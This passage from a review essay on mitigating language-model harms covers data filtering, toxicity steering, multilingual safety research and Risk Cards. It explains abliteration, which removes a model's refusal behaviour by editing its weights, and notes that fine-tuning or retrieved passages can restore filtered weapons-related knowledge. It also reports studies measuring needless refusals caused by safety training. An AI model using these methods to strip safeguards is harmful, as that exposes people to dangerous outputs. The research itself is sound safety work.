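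C4's word list causes similar trouble for other groups. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran the list and three other filters on recent web text. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, although the sample deliberately included many on which the automated systems disagreed.

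Quality filters may not be necessary for large models. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that, given enough training, large models benefit from text that such filters would reject. If this holds up, developers could drop some of the filters that penalise African American English without making their models worse.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Since the survey, researchers have become much more interested in filtering training data to keep models from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. Their pipeline searches each document for listed terms such as "pathogen" and sends documents with at least two to a neural classifier. About 92% of documents had fewer than two, and running the classifier on the rest took less than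 1% of the training computation. This largely answers the survey's concern that neural filters are slow. The pipeline also uses its word list better than C4 did, though the strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored close to chance on the harder version of a test of weapons-related biology. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining can withstand. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't a very large amount of fine-tuning. They think the harder part for an attacker may be finding good data, since the dataset they used and its tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

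They also tried augmenting the training data with biology papers that another model had rewritten to contain false information. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the weapons-related test.

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. In the most effective version, a placeholder replaces each marked token, and the model never learns to predict it.

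For the largest model, token filtering caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model needs only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text equally well. Removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both effects grew with model size. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

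The 7,000-fold figure is about pretraining and is a poor guide to how hard the knowledge is to restore. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with a leading unlearning method to catch up with an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but they used bigger models, another subject and different safeguards for comparison, so it's hard to tell which result is more typical. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training a model during pretraining to predict medical text badly. At a billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

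Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about weapons-related biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Retrieval, the survey's remedy for factual errors, can therefore reintroduce information that filtering removed. An additional safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text kept the models from using the passage, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

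### Why toxicity is different

Filtering out toxic text works less well. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that filtering makes models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. In one experiment, removing the most toxic 9% of a corpus lowered a combined measure of toxic writing by 18% and recognition by only 1%, so the trade-off looks worthwhile.

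Li and colleagues make a stronger case against filtering. They trained models with a billion parameters on C4 and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. These are the average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on the test built around minority groups:

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
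|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong activation steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic at first, but less toxic than the other model after every treatment. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activations. If it was trained on little toxic text, the direction for toxicity overlaps with those for other concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity damages them too. More toxic examples make the direction more distinct, in their account. Once 4chan exceeded about 10% of the training data, the benefit of steering shrank. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, which has the biases described earlier, and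 strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

These results are compatible with the success of filtering in biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. The steps of a laboratory technique are precise and appear in few documents, so a model that never saw those documents can't easily work them out. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a filtered model still learns the words and grammar from other text. It has only seen fewer examples of the behaviour its developers want it to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

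O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, but one of Rathi and Radford's experiments supports it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. Rathi and Radford think it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. As this explanation predicts, the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones doesn't help a model recognise toxicity, since toxic sentences consist largely of familiar words. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

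## Which gaps did the survey name, and how far have they been closed?

Kumar and colleagues closed with a list of open problems, most of which can be summarized as four recommendations. They wrote that developers should combine several interventions, choosing ones they have the access to carry out. Researchers should replace yes-or-no detectors with ones that make finer distinctions, work on languages other than English, and evaluate harms and remedies systematically.

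### Matching the remedy to the developer

A small company might build a homework helper on another company's model, using an API that returns only text. Kumar and colleagues recommend flagging and decoding methods for developers in this position, but such an API rules out every decoding method except reranking. The small company can also write instructions into the prompt. The company that trained the model can intervene at all four levels, so Kumar and colleagues assign much of the responsibility to organisations with those resources.

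Kumar and colleagues recommend combining interventions because no single one covers every harm, but combining them can also block more harmless answers. Suppose a company's homework helper uses two detectors, each of which misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and the company blocks whatever either detector flags, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful answers get through. But the company also blocks 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of harmless answers, nearly twice as many as with one detector. Detectors trained on similar labels will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the real gain in protection is smaller.

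Combining several safeguards is now standard advice. *LLM Harms*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, describes best practice as a combination of measures, including red-teaming (people deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), safety training, retrieval from nontoxic text, limits on what an AI agent may do, and filters on the finished output.

It is less clear who should provide each layer. Open-weight models have blurred the distinction between the two developers above, since a company that could never afford pretraining can now download a model and fine-tune it. One company may release a model, a second may fine-tune and republish it, and a third may put it in a customer-service app. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe such a chain in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* and conclude that they can't specify who is directly responsible for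 assessing the risks. Kumar, Balachandran and Tsvetkov co-wrote both that paper and the survey, so they have themselves acknowledged that having access to a model doesn't determine who is responsible for assessing its risks.

### Detectors that apply a written policy

Because so many interventions depend on detectors, Kumar and colleagues asked for ones that make finer distinctions and explain their decisions. A developer can't tell from a toxicity score of 95% whether the text contains a threat, a slur or ordinary swearing, or which words produced the score.

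In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight text classifiers that do much of this, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The developer writes a policy in ordinary language and sends it along with the text to be checked. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a label and its reasoning.

Developers can change this kind of detector's definition of toxicity by editing the policy, whereas an older classifier needs relabelled examples and retraining. A forum for gay users could allow reclaimed slurs among its members but ban the same words as insults, a distinction that the detectors described earlier handled badly.

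Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model reached 46.3% accuracy on OpenAI's internal test, which applies several policies, against 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5. OpenAI also reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. TechInformed adds that the computation and delay can make these models impractical for checking everything. But the smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so the homework company could run it.

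Developers can't assume that the reasoning these models display is sound, since OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the safety problems it covers. A written policy can state that African American English is not offensive in itself, but this doesn't remove dialect bias, because the model still has to recognise and understand the dialect.

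### English and everything else

When the survey came out, most research on language models and their risks was in English and reflected Western assumptions. Kumar and colleagues noted a few studies that detected harmful text in other languages, but said that work on reducing harm lagged further behind. They also pointed out that what counts as harm varies between cultures, so translating English tools isn't enough.

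The gap between safety research on English and on other languages has grown, according to *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025). Yong, Ermis and colleagues annotated nearly 300 publications and discarded 28% of them as unrelated. In the rest, even Chinese received about a tenth as much attention as English. Half of the papers on English never named the language they studied, so readers may assume that the results apply to all languages.

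Safety datasets show a similar imbalance. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 were only in English.

Some harms are specific to a language and culture, and Taiwan provides a good example. For *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin. The harmful ones include fake delivery notices from local shopping sites, "investment teachers" who recruit victims in chat groups, and slurs against Indigenous people. Some harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones. For instance, one prompt spreads a local myth that eating shrimp with lemon is poisonous, and its harmless counterpart debunks the myth.

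Hsu and colleagues compared their own detector, built on a model strong in Taiwanese Mandarin, with a general-purpose detector of the same size. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful prompts a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Their detector scored 0.17 higher overall and 0.66 higher on scams, but slightly lower on English tests. The comparison favours their detector because the same team defined the categories, trained the detector on them and built the test. Even so, the gap on scams suggests that the general-purpose detector missed most of the scams a local reader would notice.

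### Who pays for safety training?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at answering harmless ones. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether this affects speakers of some languages more than others.

Comparing a model's English answers with its Thai answers can't settle this, because the model may simply be worse at Thai. Yoon and colleagues instead compared each model with a copy whose refusal behaviour had been removed by abliteration. This technique finds a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then changes the parameters so that the model can no longer use that direction. It requires no further training. For each language L, they defined the safety cost as

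Cost(L) = P(the copy without safety training gives the more helpful answer | L)

They subtracted the cost in English to find how much more, or less, speakers of another language pay.

The experiment used Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, in versions with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues took 300 harmless prompts that look sensitive, such as "how do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. GPT-4o translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, making 1,800 prompts in six languages. GPT-5-mini judged every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. Yoon and colleagues also used a separate set of harmful prompts to measure protection, meaning how much safety training reduced the share of unsafe answers.

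Most of the non-English languages had a higher cost than English, especially in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, although the developers of both emphasise multilingual support. In most cases, their speakers also got less protection than English speakers, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers, but Chinese still had a higher cost in most models.

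Qwen 3 was the exception. Its safety training had little effect outside English, so users of other languages got fuller answers to harmless questions, but also more harmful answers.

Refusals explain only part of why the safety-trained model did worse than the copy. They were the main cause on the prompts closest to the border between harmless and harmful. On the other two sets of prompts, the safety-trained model refused hardly more often than the copy, but its answers were worse, which a test that only counts refusals would miss. When both versions answered, the judge's most common reasons for preferring one answer were that it was more practical or more comprehensive.

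To check the judge, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score part of the data for three models. Converted from the win rates they report, the costs are:

| Language | Judged by GPT-5-mini | Judged by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Chinese | 35.8% | 35.3% |
| Thai | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Korean | 44.3% | 41.8% |

A "cost" of 50% would mean that the two versions were equally helpful. All of these figures are lower, so the judges generally preferred the safety-trained version, even on prompts chosen to trigger needless caution. "Cost" is therefore a misleading name for the number by itself. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that abliteration may have damaged the copies in other ways. The safety-trained version's lead is much smaller in Korean than in English, and this comparison is more informative than the individual figures.

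That comparison would still be wrong if abliteration did more damage in some languages than in others. Yoon and colleagues tested both versions on ordinary multilingual tasks and found that the damage in other languages differed from the damage in English by less than two points on average, too little to explain the gap for Korean or Thai. But ordinary tasks may not measure the qualities the judge rewarded.

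Yoon and colleagues also avoided abliteration by training two small models from the same base, identical except that one received 20,000 English safety examples and the other 20,000 ordinary multilingual ones. English had the highest cost, 57.9%, against an average of 41.6% for four other languages. They count this as support because the base model was from the Qwen 3 family and the result matches what abliteration showed for that family. It does support the method, but it reproduces the Qwen 3 exception rather than the main finding, which still depends on abliterated models.

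The translations and the AI judge seem fairly reliable where native speakers checked them. Native speakers rated samples of the Korean and Chinese prompts close to 4.8 out of 5 for faithfulness to the English. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese also compared about 100 pairs of answers, and they agreed with the judge 88% to 93% of the time, leaving out ties. Native speakers didn't check the Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai translations, so the evidence for their quality comes from automatic checks. Even a faithful translation is still a question that an English speaker thought of, so it can't show how a model treats the scams and slurs in the Taiwanese test.

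### Risk Cards and shared tests

Kumar and colleagues observed that researchers routinely used benchmarks to measure language models' capabilities, but had no comparable practice for harms or the methods meant to reduce them. They wanted a suite of tests covering both toxicity and factual error, because researchers in the two areas often developed similar solutions separately.

In the Risk Cards proposal, from March 2023, Derczynski and colleagues distinguish a hazard (something that could cause harm), a harm (the damage itself) and a risk (how likely the harm is and how bad it would be). Bleach under the sink is a hazard, and a chemical burn is a harm. A model's false statements pose a high risk when someone asks about politics and perhaps a low one when someone is writing a novel.

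Each card defines one risk, places it in existing taxonomies, cites evidence of harm, and gives sample prompts with harmful outputs. It also lists who could suffer which harm, and under what conditions. The card for hate speech lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the group under attack, and legal harm to the publisher. Only the legal harm requires a further step, publishing the text without disavowing it.

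To assess a product, an auditor would:

1. Describe the application and record the exact model and settings.
2. Choose the cards that fit the intended users and languages.
3. Choose assessors, including people from the groups at risk, and preferably independent of the company that provides the model.
4. Test the model by hand for each risk, recording how many prompts they tried and which ones produced harm.
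5. Write a report and add new examples to the shared collection.

Derczynski and colleagues prefer human testing partly because automatic detectors become outdated. Some detectors flagged every message containing "toot" as profane, which caused trouble on Mastodon, a social network where posts were called "toots". They also argue that assessors who see only a score stop learning how a model fails.

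Derczynski and colleagues give good reasons to involve people, but their risk cards don't provide the common measure that the survey asked for. Each team chooses which cards to use and how to test, so two reports may not be comparable. The cards deliberately don't name the model behind each sample output, because models change quickly. The first set was only in English, and they concede that the collection depends on enough people continuing to maintain it.

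RefusEU, a dataset by Krasnodębska and colleagues, is closer to a common measure. Its test set has 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages, split equally among 14 types of hazard. The score is the percentage of prompts that get a harmful answer. The standard version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.6% in English and 34.6% in Latvian. Its average over all 12 languages was about 10%, which doesn't reflect either score, so there is good reason to report the worst language as well.

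Krasnodębska and colleagues also used RefusEU to test a remedy. They started with abliterated Llama models and trained them to refuse harmful requests, using either English examples or examples in all 12 languages. These are the average percentages of harmful answers:

| Model | Abliterated | English training only | Training in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
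| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

They conclude that English training is not sufficient. The larger model's results support this, since it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts after English training. The smaller model's results do not, because English training left it with fewer harmful answers on average. The multilingual training set was also 12 times as large, so the larger model may have benefited partly from having more examples.

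A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on this test. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes a similar criticism of multilingual safety benchmarks, arguing that they treat safety as a choice between refusing and complying, and so miss conversations in which a model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. The survey's combined suite for toxicity and factual error would need to measure much more than either test does.

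### Is the survey actionable?

Kumar and colleagues call their survey an "actionable overview". Balachandran presented the survey together with the Risk Cards in a talk, *Actionable Directions for Reporting and Mitigating Language Model Harms*, and called the survey a practical guide for researchers and practitioners.

But the survey rarely helps a practitioner choose a method. It gives almost no figures for how much any method reduces a harm, and it doesn't rank the methods. PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and MuCoLa all appear in the same cell of its main table, although Kumar's earlier paper had compared MuCoLa with DExperts on the same prompts. The survey also doesn't explain how Kumar and colleagues searched for papers, so a reader can't tell whether a cell is empty because nobody had tried that approach or because they missed the work.

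These criticisms can be partly answered from the survey itself. There was no common evaluation, so the figures came from different models, prompts and detectors, and a ranking based on them would have been unreliable. Kumar and colleagues also presented the harms as case studies and expected newer research to replace the methods. These are convincing reasons not to rank the methods, but weaker reasons to leave out effect sizes, since the survey could have reported each figure with its model and test. They also don't excuse the missing search method.

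Chen and colleagues did describe their search. They registered a plan in advance, screened 1,986 records from 2021 to mid-2025, and kept 200. They also cover the environmental and economic harms that Kumar and colleagues left out. They arrange the harms roughly by stage of development, but divide the remedies into technical approaches and policy responses. Kumar and colleagues arrange the remedies by stage, which is more useful for the homework company because it shows which methods require access that the company lacks. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Ziems, Zhao and colleagues also work through the stages of development, and argue that developers should address human concerns at each one.

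Chen and colleagues also report effect sizes, but take them from other papers. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched produced 40% less disallowed content than an early version. Training a small Llama model on written principles cut successful attempts to bypass its safeguards by 41%. In another study, rejecting bad tokens during generation halved toxic outputs. These figures measure different outcomes, so we can't use them to tell which of the three methods would work best for a homework helper.
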